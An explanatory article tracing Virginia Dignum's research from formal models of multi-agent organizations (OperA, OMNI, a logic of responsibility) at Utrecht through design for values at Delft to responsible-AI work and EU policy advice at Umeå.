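# Virginia Dignum's path from multi-agent systems to responsible AI: Utrecht, Delft and Umeå

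## The Utrecht research on organizations of software agents

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden, where she directs the AI Policy Lab, a centre that studies how policy can manage the effects of AI on society. She grew up in Portugal and built her first AI system in Lisbon in 1986. She took her doctorate at Utrecht University in 2004, went on to Delft University of Technology, where she turned to designing technology around human values, and moved to Umeå in 2018. Many people now know her as an adviser on AI ethics to the European Union, UNESCO and the United Nations. Her earlier research was on formal models of how programs written by different people can work together under common rules. She and her colleagues developed the main models at Utrecht.

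A dentist's practice can illustrate the terms of that research. One program might look for an appointment on behalf of a patient while another manages the dentist's calendar. Each is an *agent*, a program that pursues goals and chooses its own actions in an environment. Together they form a *multi-agent system*, in which several agents, possibly built by different people, interact. The receptionist who hands out free slots has a *role*, a position with its own objectives, rights and duties that different agents can take on, just as one receptionist can replace another. The rule that the receptionist must offer a cancelled slot to whoever has waited longest is a *norm*, an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition that an agent can follow or violate. A designer creates an *agent organization* by writing down the goals, roles and rules of such a system separately from the agents that will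 fill it.

### From Lisbon to Utrecht

The 1986 system helped to plan subsidized housing. According to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI*, an undated profile of Dignum, the system once proposed giving a family a home where other people were already living. Dignum concluded that an AI system is only as good as its data. She was recalling the incident decades later, and the lesson has no link to agents or norms. But her work in 2005 again involved allocating something scarce under rules, in this case organs.

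After Lisbon, Dignum worked for years with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. By 2002 she was publishing under two affiliations, Utrecht University and the Dutch insurer Achmea. Her research reflects the business setting and often deals with contracts, stakeholders and coordination costs. Her doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (Dignum, 2004), presented the model she named OperA. John-Jules Meyer, Frank Dignum and Hans Weigand supervised the thesis and had co-written a 2002 paper with her that contains the model's main parts.

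### The 2002 model

When a designer builds a multi-agent system one agent at a time, the behavior of the whole emerges from interactions among agents with their own goals, beliefs and abilities. That behavior is hard to specify or manage from outside. In *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2002) argued that this is unacceptable for a business, which needs some stability, some predictability and a commitment to its strategy. These are requirements for the whole system, and an individual agent need not know about them or have them as goals. A designer could avoid the problem by custom-building every agent, but the paper focused on open systems, where outsiders write the agents in different languages and on different principles.

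So they described the organization first and left the agents out of the description. The *organizational model* has four parts, written OM = (R, CF, I, N):

- R is the set of roles. Each has goals, norms and rules of interaction. In the paper's example, a society for trading goods, the roles are seller, buyer, a market master who introduces the two, and a registrar who keeps track of the participants. Some roles exclude each other: an agent cannot be banker and seller at the same time.
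- CF is the communicative framework, which lets agents of different make understand one another. It fixes a vocabulary and the kinds of message that agents may send. In `accept(seller, buyer, bid(€500, bicycle))`, "accept" is a kind of message, and the vocabulary settles what counts as a bid or a bicycle.
- I is the set of interaction scripts. A script covers one scene, such as registering goods or settling a trade, and the model also fixes which scene can follow which. Scripts work with *landmarks*, conditions that must hold at certain points. How the agents get from one landmark to the next is up to them, so a designer who wants more control adds more landmarks.
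- N is the set of norms. One of them obliges the buyer to pay for the goods in the scene where the trade is settled.

The designer breaks down the society's overall purpose, to generate transactions, until each piece can serve as the goal of a role. The overall purpose is not a separate item in the list.

Agents join in a second step, through *social contracts*. An agent that is given a role it applied for agrees to the role's goals and norms for a certain period and under certain conditions, much as an employee does with a company. The organizational model, the agents and these contracts make up the *social model*. Different agents can sign the contracts, so one organizational model can have many populations.

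The agents then make *interaction contracts* with each other about how they will play a particular scene, and these complete the third and last part, the *interaction model*. The paper's example is a contract for the sale of a bicycle at 500 euros. The seller has two days to hand over the bicycle, and the buyer then has one day to pay. If the seller fails to deliver, the deal is cancelled. If the buyer pays late, the price goes up by 10 euros. The authors also drew the contract as a graph of all the states it can reach. In one of the end states, the buyer has the bicycle and never pays the 510 euros. The contract has no clause for this, so it has to be dealt with under the norms of the society, for instance by expelling the buyer.

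### Agents as black boxes

Dignum and colleagues based this work on the explicit premise that an agent is a black box to the society. The designer does not know the agent's internal structure and cannot set requirements for it, so can steer the agent only from the outside, with norms, rules and sanctions.

The premise shaped the logic in which the authors wrote their contracts. They could not refer to an agent's specific actions, since these are invisible, so they used an operator that means "agent a sees to it that", followed by an observable result. An obligation marks some states as preferable for the agent but leaves the others possible. An agent that ends up in a state that is not preferable is in violation, and a sanction is a further obligation that it can meet to clear the violation.

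An organization specified in this way can admit any agent that can communicate and fulfil the role, whoever built it, but the specification does not guarantee how agents will actually behave. Dignum and her co-authors conceded that the order a designer has in mind is "fictive" until real agents arrive with goals of their own. They cited the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who had argued that enforcing norms is not enough to produce social order among autonomous agents, and that a society must also cope with behavior nobody intended. Their model accommodates such behavior by allowing interaction contracts that the designer did not foresee, but it has no method for telling in advance whether those contracts will do harm.

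### OMNI: from values to rules

OperA included norms but hardly addressed where they come from. This matters in fields such as health care, where outside laws and regulations apply and often change. If programmers build a regulation into the code through a long chain of design decisions, it is hard to find what to alter when the regulation changes. In *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2005), Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum combined OperA with HARMONIA, a framework by Javier Vázquez-Salceda and Frank Dignum that refines abstract norms step by step into procedures. They named the combination OMNI, for Organizational Model for Normative Institutions.

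OMNI has three dimensions, and the designer works through each of them at three levels.

| Level | Normative dimension | Organizational dimension | Ontological dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Values and abstract norms | Objectives and stakeholders | General concepts such as "norm" and "role" |
| Concrete | Concrete norms and rules | Roles and scene scripts | Concepts of the field, such as "organ" |
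| Implementation | Protocols, rule interpreters, detection of violations | Agents and their contracts | Terms and messages that the agents actually use |

The starting point is the organization's *statutes*, which consist of its values, its objectives and its context (the other organizations that influence it). The main example is Spain's National Organization for Transplants (ONT) and CARREL, a multi-agent system that would help it allocate organs and tissues. ONT's main objective is to increase donation. Its context is the Spanish health system, along with Spanish and European law. Its values include an "appropriate", "correct" and "equal" distribution of organs.

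These words are vague, and the context sharpens some of them. Spanish health law turns "equal" into a ban on discrimination by race, sex or ideology, and a royal decree adds that no money may change hands. For "appropriate", the authors carried the derivation through to rules a program can apply:

1. The value is `D(appropriate(distribution))`, where D stands for what the organization desires.
2. The value becomes an abstract norm, `O_ONT(appropriate(distribution))`: ONT is obliged to distribute organs appropriately. Article 19 of the royal decree requires quality and safety, so one part of the norm becomes `O_ONT(ensure_quality(piece))`, a "piece" being an organ or tissue.
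3. The concrete norm settles who must do what, and when. Hospitals must ensure the quality of the organs they offer. CARREL must obtain the information about quality from the hospital before it assigns the organ: `O_CARREL(get_quality(organ, hospital) < do(assign(organ, recipient)))`, where `<` means "before".
4. The norm becomes a rule, `¬done(get_quality(organ, hospital)) → [assign(organ, recipient)] V1`. The square brackets mean "after this action, it is always the case that". If CARREL has not obtained the information and assigns the organ anyway, violation V1 occurs.

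The last step relies on a technique that Meyer had published in 1988. A program cannot execute a norm, because a norm states what ought to happen. Meyer translated "a is obligatory" into "not doing a leads to a violation", and a program can detect violations.

Enforcement depends on who breaks the rule. The part of CARREL that assigns organs is an internal agent, which the designers built to obey, so V1 is a safety check in case that agent malfunctions. Hospitals send external agents, and for these the authors did write out a full violation. A hospital that receives an organ must report the result of the transplant within a day. If it does not, an agent in a police role detects the lapse, requests the missing report, informs ONT's board and logs the incident. This deadline is negotiable. In a sample social contract, a hospital's agent gets three days for the first report instead of the one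 day the role allows.

Each rule is linked to the norm it was derived from, and each norm to the value or article of law behind it, so when the law changes, an engineer can find the rules it affects. An agent that can reason about norms can use the same links, for example to depart from a protocol in an emergency without breaking the norm that the protocol serves. Deriving requirements from values also resembles the *design for values* that Dignum took up at Delft.

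The rules may not capture all of the value they are derived from. The paper deliberately gives no logic of values. Instead, it treats the norms attached to a value as defining its meaning within the organization, and a norm belongs on the list if following it always leads to states that realize the value more fully. People have to judge whether a norm meets that test, and no proof can show that the list is complete. The final rule establishes only that CARREL asked the hospital about quality, and an honest inquiry can still get a wrong answer. The hospital's role includes a norm to keep patient data accurate, but none of the rules listed for that role enforces it. CARREL's admission procedure has a checkpoint for correct data, but the paper does not explain how an agent would establish that the data are correct, so a false record like the one in Lisbon could still get through.

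Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recognized that some norms cannot be checked at all, such as a rule that reviewers should judge a conference paper on its quality and not on personal grounds. Because a reviewer's reasons are internal, they proposed requiring reviewers to state objective reasons, which the organization can at least read. Dignum's later *glass box* approach to AI systems is also limited to what an observer can see from outside.

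### A logic of responsibility and reorganization

OMNI describes a static organization. By the end of 2006, Dignum was studying how organizations change, with a Veni grant, which the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research gives to researchers soon after their doctorate. *Towards formal semantics for reorganization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006), a Utrecht technical report from that December, acknowledges the grant. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) is a fuller version. It went online in 2018 but dates from the Delft years, as it cites nothing more recent than 2010.

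The logic represents time as a branching tree of possible states of the world and marks which agents influence which steps. This makes it possible to distinguish three things that people conflate in ordinary speech. An agent may be *capable* of bringing about a result. It *attempts* to do so if every next step under its influence leads to that result, and it *sees to it* if it also influences every possible next step, so that no one can interfere. The logic still treats agents as black boxes, because an attempt counts only if an outsider could recognize it. A sociology lecturer who fails to teach a class in nuclear physics has made no serious attempt in this sense, whatever he intended.

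The most useful definition is that of *initiative*, the part of responsibility that the authors chose to formalize. For a role r and a result φ:

`I_r φ  iff  for some agent a and some role q:  play(a, r, O) ∧ ◇( H_ar φ ∨ H_ar incharge(O, q, φ) )`

Here `play(a, r, O)` means that agent a holds role r in organization O, and `H_ar` means that a, acting in that role, attempts something. The symbol `∨` means "or", and `◇` means "sooner or later, whatever course events take". Role r therefore has the initiative for φ if an agent holds the role and will sooner or later try either to achieve φ or to put some role in charge of it. A vacant role has no initiative, and having the initiative does not guarantee success. Under a companion definition of supervision, if a project leader delegates a task and the attempt fails, the task returns to whoever is project leader at the time.

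The authors tested the logic on the Dutch gas market. Before liberalization, a monopolist was in charge of providing gas. In the model, it cannot buy gas, transport it or manage the local flow itself, but it can delegate these tasks to a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. The logic can be used to prove that, for every objective, some role has the initiative, and that the organization has the necessary capabilities. Without the monopolist, the other three can still do everything they could before, but no one is in charge of the whole and no one can delegate. In the 2006 report, the authors fix this by replacing the three with agents that can set up delegation relations among themselves.

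In general, Dignum and Dignum allowed an organization to change its staff, its structure of delegation, or its objectives. Under their rule, an organization should reorganize if the cost of the change, plus the cost of reaching its objectives afterwards, is no higher than the cost of reaching them without the change. They called their account of the changes naive, and the rule assumes that somebody knows these costs.

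A larger limitation is that the logic in the later paper assumes dutiful agents. A role in charge of a result always has the initiative for it, which means that its holder will sooner or later act. Dignum and Dignum noted that in a richer theory, the agent would only be obliged to act, and they left norms for future work. The OperA and OMNI models allow for disobedient agents but lack the logic's account of who must take the initiative. The logic also covers only who must get something done, not who has to answer for it afterwards, which is the question at the centre of Dignum's later work on responsible AI.

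### What the group built and tested

Most of the evidence for these models is worked designs like the ones above and a formal semantics, an exact account of what each expression is true of. *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) also describes a practical trial at a large Dutch insurer. The insurer was evidently Achmea, since the paper cites a master's thesis called *Multi-Agent System for Achmea* in connection with the prototype.

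The insurer's specialists in non-life insurance were spread across its business units. They often took a problem to the nearest colleague when someone elsewhere knew more. A project that began in 2001 gave them quarterly workshops and a shared database. After about a year, a survey found that they valued the workshops but hardly used the database. People wanted to share what they knew within a trusted group, on terms they could negotiate each time.

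OperA suited that wish, and the team used it to design a "Knowledge Market" in which each specialist would have a personal agent. A gatekeeper admits members, a matchmaker finds partners, a notary registers agreements and a monitor tracks deadlines. In an invented but typical contract, Anne gives Bob a report on competitors' prices, and in return Bob owes Anne comments within three days and his new pricing concept within a month.

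The team built much less than it designed. In the prototype, two agents exchanged descriptions of knowledge through a matchmaker, and a simple points system replaced the negotiated favors. The team built it twice, with two freely available toolkits, to find out whether such tools could support agent societies. A robust version and an evaluation with users remained plans. Dignum and colleagues wrote that there was not yet enough evidence that agents add value to knowledge management. They also pointed out that OperA produces a conceptual model rather than a running system, so an engineer cannot use it directly to verify, for example, that a society will never get stuck.

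Software tools for the models developed slowly. In 2005 the makers of OMNI were only starting to develop software support, and were still working on automatic checks that a protocol agreed between agents respects the landmarks of its scene. The logic later became the formal basis for OperettA, a program for designing and analyzing organizations. The logic's authors and their colleagues also used it to describe robot soccer and crisis management. None of these papers reports a test with many agents, or with agents that outsiders had built for their own purposes, which is the situation the models were meant for.

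## Delft, the turn to human values, and the move to Umeå in 2018

Dignum, then treasurer of the Benelux AI association, moved from Utrecht to Delft University of Technology within a year of December 2008. The association's newsletter, which printed board members' addresses, listed her at Utrecht that month (BNVKI Newsletter, 2008) and a year later in the information and communication technology section of Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management (Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence, 2009). She is usually said to have become an associate professor there in 2009, which fits these dates, but neither address list gives her rank. TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum elected EurAI Fellow* (2018) confirms that she held that rank by May 2018.

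### Agents as first responders

Dignum continued her work on agent organizations at Delft. At Utrecht, she and Okouya had presented a prototype of *OperettA*, the design tool for OperA models (Okouya and Dignum, 2008). At Delft she kept working on the tool with Huib Aldewereld, and they presented it as a development environment (Aldewereld and Dignum, 2011).

In *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination*, Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum used the tool to model an emergency. Fans of the football clubs Feyenoord and Ajax are fighting after a match, some are badly hurt, and one group will not let medics reach the other's injured. The first responders form an organization with two roles, police officer and medic. Police officers can break up fights and force people to move. Medics can assess the injured and take them to the ambulance, but they cannot clear a path, so the medic role depends on the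 police role to do that. Landmarks set the order of the work, so medics must locate the injured before they can rescue them.

The authors wrote the reasoning for such agents in GOAL, a programming language for agents that pursue goals. At first, a medic's only available objective is to locate the injured, which it adopts as a goal. It tells the other medics where it has looked and whom it has found. Once it believes it has searched everywhere, it records the landmark as reached, and the rescue becomes its next option. If a fan blocks the way, the medic considers delegating the problem to a police officer, who should report back when the path is clear.

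Agents from outside may not understand a specification like this, so Jensen and colleagues also considered using middleware, a separate program that reads the specification and assigns the tasks. They distinguished agents that want to achieve the organization's objectives from agents that may prefer their own and therefore need monitoring and sanctions. As in the Utrecht logic, they worked out only the first case and left the second for later, although agents of the second kind are the main reason for having norms.

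Dignum also studied how people and intelligent systems work together, as ITU's *Virginia Dignum*, a biography from the Delft years, records.

### Design for values

*Design for values*, also known as value-sensitive design, is engineering that identifies the human values at stake and turns them into explicit design requirements. Its premise is that no design is free of values. For example, engineers who never discuss privacy still determine how much of it their users will have. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Design, Research, Education, and Collaboration*, the resulting technology should be morally acceptable, meaning it respects the relevant moral values, and socially accepted, meaning it addresses the values and needs of the people it affects.

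In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) singled out the *value hierarchy* as a tool of this approach that is particularly relevant to AI. It has values at the top, general norms below them and specific requirements at the bottom. For a care robot with a camera, the value of privacy might lead to the norm that the robot records no more than the care requires, and that norm to the requirement that it deletes all video after a day. Read downward, the hierarchy shows the purpose of each item. The robot deletes video for the sake of limited recording, and limits recording for the sake of privacy. Read upward, it shows what counts as meeting each norm or value. In this context, deleting video after a day counts as limited recording, which counts as respect for privacy.

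This is close to how OMNI derived rules from values, and Dignum drew the connection herself. The work she cited on linking values to formal requirements included a 2010 paper by Aldewereld, Frank Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and a colleague on making norms concrete.

The university brought this work together in the Delft Design for Values Institute. The blog post *Joining Design for Values Institute* (March 2017) announced its opening and its four research themes: how to put values into operation, how to assess them, how they change and how they conflict. The institute linked five faculties. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven was its first scientific director (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022), and Dignum was its executive director, according to TU Delft's *Dr. M. V. Dignum*.

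### Three ethical theories and one trolley

In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum asked how a machine should act when every option is bad. Her worked example was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track, and an observer can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. She used it to represent more practical dilemmas, such as when a rescue robot must decide whom to save first, or when a care robot's user wants something other than the best care.

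She compared three families of ethical theory. The table gives the answer under each for a machine that puts "conservation" first. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's classification of values, conservation covers security, conformity and tradition.

| Theory | An action is right if | What the machine must reason about | Trolley case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | it has the best consequences | The outcomes of its actions | Save the larger number |
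| Deontology | it accords with a moral rule or principle | Its possible actions and how they relate to norms | Consult traffic law and possibly human rights |
| Virtue ethics | a virtuous agent would do it | Its motives, the actions they lead to and the consequences | Do nothing, since a virtuous person does no deliberate harm |

Dignum added that someone taking a human-rights approach would not pull the lever, because each life is valuable in itself and nobody may decide on the lives of others.

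All three theories share a practical problem. The consequences of an action have no limit in space or time, so a consequentialist machine has to stop calculating at a fairly arbitrary point. Using rules or virtues instead does not avoid this, because a machine can usually tell whether two duties are compatible only by looking at their effects. Dignum presented her account of how to build such machines as a sketch and did not implement or test one.

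### Four ways to reach a decision

A machine does not have to settle a dilemma by itself. Dignum described four arrangements for settling one. Another of her examples, a medicine dispenser with too little of a drug for two patients, can illustrate them. She mentioned the dispenser only in passing, so the details here are invented.

- Under *human control*, a person decides. The dispenser alerts a nurse, and it must give her enough information, early enough, to make a good choice.
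- Under *regulation*, the surroundings keep the machine out of dilemmas, much as a smart highway controls the cars on it. The hospital keeps enough stock to avoid shortages and fixes in advance who goes first if one occurs.
- An *artificial moral agent* weighs the moral consequences itself and explains its choice in moral terms. The dispenser compares the two patients' needs and reports its reasons.
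- A *random* mechanism draws lots. The argument for it is that if both options are wrong, it may be best not to choose deliberately.

Regulation is the closest to the Utrecht models. Dignum's requirements for it include a formal link from values to norms to behavior, and institutions that monitor and control. The moral reasoning takes place before the system runs. OMNI worked in much the same way, except that it expected hospitals' agents to break rules now and then. Regulation in the 2017 sense is supposed to make deviation impossible.

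### Why the values should be explicit

An ethical theory does not determine what a machine should value. A consequentialist dispenser should do what is best for most people, but "best" could refer to health, wealth or sustainability. Schwartz had found that people in different cultures recognize much the same values but rank them differently, and Dignum argued that the ranking affects what a machine does. A self-driving car that ranks pleasure highly is more likely to protect its passenger, while one that ranks benevolence highly may protect pedestrians.

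Designers who do not state how they rank values still build a ranking into the system, and nobody else can examine or dispute it. Dignum therefore wanted designers to identify their own values and those of stakeholders in a participatory process, and to record the result. She expected this to improve understanding of autonomous systems and trust in them.

Dignum did not think that a vote would be enough. Crowdsourcing can reveal what a community values, but people may accept something immoral or reject something moral. She compared it to the emperor at the circus reading the wishes of the crowd. People's answers also depend on their role. In research she cited on self-driving cars, people chose differently as members of the public than as owners of the car. She suggested combining surveys of a community's values with ethical theory, but did not explain which should prevail when the two disagree.

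### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum proposed three requirements for AI systems, the *ART principles*. Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, an article that takes the European labor market as its case, proposes them too. *Responsible Autonomy* defines them as follows:

- Accountability means that one can derive the decision from the algorithms and data that the system used, including its representation of moral values and social norms.
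- Responsibility means that a clear chain links the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and everyone else who contributed to it.
- Transparency means that people can inspect the algorithms and the data, including where the data came from and how they change.

Suppose the dispenser gives the last dose to the first patient and the second patient's family complains. If the system is accountable, the hospital can show that it ranked urgency above waiting time and rated the first patient's case as more urgent. The chain of responsibility runs from the nurse who relied on the machine to the managers who approved the ranking and the company that programmed it. Transparency lets an investigator check the patient records behind the rating and trace any error in them to its origin. The rules written for CARREL gave no obvious way to trace such an error.

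In Dignum's account, who answers for a decision depends on how it is made. When a human is in control, she assigned accountability, responsibility and transparency to the user. Under regulation, institutions are accountable and responsible, and the system has to be transparent. If the machine draws lots, no one can be accountable or responsible. She was less consistent about artificial moral agents. In one place she made the system accountable through its explanations and responsible through its deliberation. In another she described a machine as responsible but not accountable, because it caused the decision but may be unable to explain it. "Responsible" here means little more than being the cause. A dispenser can be a cause in this sense, though no one can demand an apology or compensation from it. Her chain of responsibility, by contrast, leads to people. Dignum acknowledged that the concepts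 were unsettled and called for definitions that would still apply as machines' decisions moved further from human control.

In her Utrecht research, Dignum had taken an organization's values as given and asked which roles and rules it needed. By 2017 she was asking whose values the rules expressed and who answered for the outcome. She still derived norms from values and used logics of obligation, but she largely dropped the premise that an agent is a black box, because she now wanted algorithms that people could inspect. One of her proposals for explaining decisions, though, was a tree of reasoning modules, each of which could remain a black box.

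### When values conflict

Values can conflict in a design, and stating them does not remove the conflict. A care robot that always follows its user's wishes will sometimes harm the user's health. Dignum called this problem "moral overload" when a system has to incorporate many values at once. Her first answer was that good design can sometimes satisfy values that seem opposed. For example, a hospital that stocks more of a scarce drug no longer has to choose between two patients.

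This cannot work for a true dilemma, which by her own account has no optimal solution. For such cases she relied on a procedure of identifying the values people hold, openly setting priorities among them, choosing who or what will make the decision, and formally linking the values to the requirements. The procedure gives critics something definite to dispute, but it does not lead every team to the same design. In the trolley case, all three answers in the table start from the same top value but differ because the machine also needs an ethical theory. Dignum noted that even the order in which the machine applies its rules can change the result. Somebody therefore has to make choices that the values do not determine, and *Responsible Autonomy* does not settle who has the authority to make them.

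### The move to Umeå

Dignum became a professor at Umeå University in October 2018. She was among the first professors recruited through the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), Sweden's largest individual research programme, which has private funding from the Wallenberg foundation. According to Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018), WASP had a total budget of more than 3.5 billion Swedish kronor and aimed for more than 50 new professors and more than 300 new PhDs.

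In that announcement, Dignum said the post attracted her because it would let her study the societal, ethical and cultural impact of AI and develop methods and tools for aligning AI systems with human values. She also hoped to bring the humanities and social sciences together with engineering, since AI could no longer be seen as only a technical discipline. She found the scale of the funding "quite amazing" and saw great potential in the programme's combination of AI with autonomous systems.

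Dignum did not say why she left Delft. The new post made her a full professor with a research group that WASP paid for, which probably influenced her decision. Working across disciplines can hardly be the whole explanation, because she already worked in a policy faculty at Delft and helped run an institute that spanned five faculties. Her new group, Social and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, had four members at the time of the announcement, and the university expected it to grow to about twelve. She remained associated with her old faculty at Delft and sat on the scientific board of the Design for Values Institute.

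She also took the agent research with her. Umeå University's *Artificial intelligence for humans* (2019) describes two kinds of work she might do there: design methods that take ethics into account, and AI-based methods for making sure a system behaves as expected under laws and norms. The second had been an aim of OMNI. Her web page from early 2019, *Virginia Dignum*, lists responsible AI as the first of three lines of research, followed by the formal analysis of social interaction among autonomous participants and the design of teams in which people work with agents.

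## Responsible AI research and policy advice at Umeå since 2018

### The glass box approach

At Delft, Dignum had wanted people to be able to inspect the algorithms and data behind a decision, but this is not always possible. A neural network may be hard to explain, a company may need to protect trade secrets, and publishing a system's inputs may violate someone's privacy. Within a year of her move to Umeå, she and three colleagues, including Frank Dignum, proposed a way to govern such systems in *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019). They pointed out that human decisions can also be opaque, and that society handles this through audits, contracts and monitoring.

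Their *glass box* is a set of limits on what may go into a system and what may come out. Designers derive the limits from moral values, and an observer can check them without knowing how the system works inside. There are two stages:

1. In the *interpretation stage*, designers and stakeholders translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements for inputs and outputs. They link value and norm in the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a mortgage application, for example, asking customers only for what they already tell the tax agency might count as respecting their privacy. The requirement is then that no other personal data enters the system.
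2. In the *observation stage*, people or programs check the system against the requirements, using formal proof, simulation or monitoring.

The paper's main example is a bank's system for deciding on mortgages. Fairness can mean at least three things here, and each needs a different check.

| Fairness between | Example of a norm | What an observer must look at |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and customer | Grant the loan if monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income | One application and its outcome |
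| Different customers | Give the same decision to customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes are within $100 of each other, for loans within $5,000 of each other | The outcomes for all similar customers |
| Past and present | Do not change policy drastically without warning | Outcomes over time |

The 30% norm is easy to check. If a customer expects to earn $4,000 a month and the payments would be $1,000, or 25%, a system that refuses the loan breaks the norm. If the payments would be $1,400, or 35%, the system may refuse or accept, because the norm only forbids refusals below the threshold. The test works equally well for a neural network and a set of handwritten rules.

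The norm for similar customers is harder to apply. Taken literally, it means that a customer who earns $3,000 a month must get the same decision as one who earns $3,100, who must get the same decision as one who earns $3,200, and so on. With enough applicants for similar loans, the bank would have to accept everyone in an age bracket or no one. Aler Tubella and colleagues wanted the bank's choice of norms to be explicit so that others could dispute it, but they did not defend these particular norms.

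A glass box can also be too strict or too loose. If the bank may never charge more than 1.5 times the central bank's interest rate, the limit becomes unworkable when that rate falls to zero. A limit of two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem but may not guarantee much fairness.

### What the glass box kept from OMNI

OMNI had also refined values into norms and then into rules. *A Model of Almost Everything*, an early account of OMNI by Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum, already used "counts as" to connect abstract norms to concrete ones. The glass box also brought back the black-box premise of the Utrecht models, a premise Dignum had largely dropped at Delft.

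The two approaches differ in what happens after a violation. OMNI specifies who must watch for violations and what they should do, such as replacing a conference reviewer who misses a deadline. The glass box includes tests but no roles or sanctions. A test shows only whether the system adheres to a value under a particular interpretation, and Aler Tubella and colleagues left enforcement to standards and legislation. The glass box therefore draws more on HARMONIA, the half of OMNI that refined norms, than on Dignum's own OperA, which supplied the organizational model.

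However, the glass box is easier than OMNI to apply to existing systems. A designer using OMNI specifies an organization before agents join it, whereas an auditor could put a glass box around a finished product and check it against both American and European interpretations of a value.

### When a value has no agreed measure

A glass box guarantees adherence to a value only if its interpretation of the value is right. The right interpretation can be difficult to find, as with fairness in hiring, for which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes several families of measures. One compares the rates at which an employer hires people from different groups, and another compares the error rates for those groups.

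Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A system that selects exactly the qualified applicants has equal error rates, since it makes no errors in either group. But it hires women at half the rate of men, so it fails the 80% rule, a rule of thumb in US law that one group's hiring rate should be at least 80% of another's. To pass, the system would have to reject 23 qualified men or hire 18 unqualified women, for example, and its error rates would then differ. A glass box can enforce either measure, but the designers have to choose which one. The inputs and outputs may also not show who was qualified.

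In *ACROCPoLis* (Aler Tubella, Coelho Mollo et al., 2023), Dignum and ten co-authors noted that most statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another and that some kinds of unfairness cannot be measured at all. They therefore offered a vocabulary for describing disputes about fairness instead of another test. Its seven components are actors, context, resources, outcome, criteria, power and the links among them.

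Their running example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe, the company that built it, replied that this was to be expected because recorded reoffending rates differed. The framework helps to show where the two sides disagreed. Both accepted that the gap existed, that race should not be a criterion and that judges made the final decision. But ProPublica counted racism in past arrests and convictions as part of the context, while Northpointe stressed that courts were short of resources. ProPublica also thought that COMPAS had too much influence over judges. The framework is deliberately neutral about who is right, so someone still has to judge whether the outcome is fair.

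In the 2023 framework, software does not normally count as an actor, because actors must be moral agents. The actors are people, groups and institutions, and COMPAS belongs mainly to the context. In OperA, by contrast, a program could hold a role and accept duties.

The 2023 paper also acknowledged that, because YouTube's recommendation algorithm is secret, testing its inputs and outputs only partly reveals how it produces its results. Two systems can also reach the same measured level of fairness in different ways. *Ethical implications of fairness interventions* (2022) points out that whether engineers correct for unfairness during training or afterwards may change who is affected.

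The 2019 paper left the construction of actual glass boxes to later work. Dignum said in a keynote at the 2022 Web Conference that her group was still developing the framework.

### Responsibility lies with people

Dignum's 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* had already argued that people are responsible for AI systems because they decide on, design, build and use them, and that these systems have real consequences whether or not they can reason about ethics. Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft, presented this as the book's main argument in a review. However, the book also discussed ethical reasoning by machines and described responsible AI as a code of behavior for AI systems as well as for people.

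In 2017 Dignum sometimes called a machine "responsible" because it caused a decision. By 2022 she had taken a firmer position that excluded this usage. In the keynote and in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022), she rejected the idea that responsible AI gives machines some responsibility for their actions, since this would relieve people and organizations of theirs. She argued that people and organizations must answer both for what a system does and for their decision to use AI at all.

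Dignum wrote that AI systems, being tools, are "fully under the control" of their owners or users. This is hard to believe of a system that learns, and in the next sentence she conceded that autonomy and learning require special care in design. But her view of responsibility does not depend on full control, just as a dog's owner may have to answer for a bite that the owner could not have prevented.

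Identifying the people responsible is harder. The book's preface says that "we are all responsible for responsible AI", which does little to help a patient decide whom to sue. Yorke-Smith observed that the book doesn't detail how people should act in practice, and he would have liked case studies, though he added that one could hardly expect such details from a book about principles. The Utrecht logic was narrower, but it could identify the role in charge of each task.

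*Relational Artificial Intelligence* was also more skeptical of "ethics by design", the technical integration of ethical reasoning into a system. The glass box paper had listed it as one of three parts of responsible AI, but three years later Dignum associated the phrase with the belief that technology can solve social problems. She drew on feminist theory and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity is based on relationships with others, to argue that the right action depends on the situation and the people involved. Her argument is hard to reconcile with a fixed list of requirements, although a glass box does tie each interpretation to a context.

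### The European Commission's expert group

Dignum was one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and released the final version on April 8, 2019. Smuha (2019), the group's former coordinator, described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

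The guidelines state that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They begin with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derive seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability, and then a list of questions for people who build or deploy a system. By July 2020, when its mandate ended, the group had also produced 33 policy and investment recommendations, a web-based self-assessment tool and a report on three sectors, according to the European Commission.

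The progression from principles to practical questions resembles Dignum's research, but the resemblance is not enough to credit her with it. The Commission had asked for guidance that practitioners could apply, and the group started from another advisory body's statement. Dignum had also co-written AI4People, an earlier ethical framework, though with a dozen other authors.

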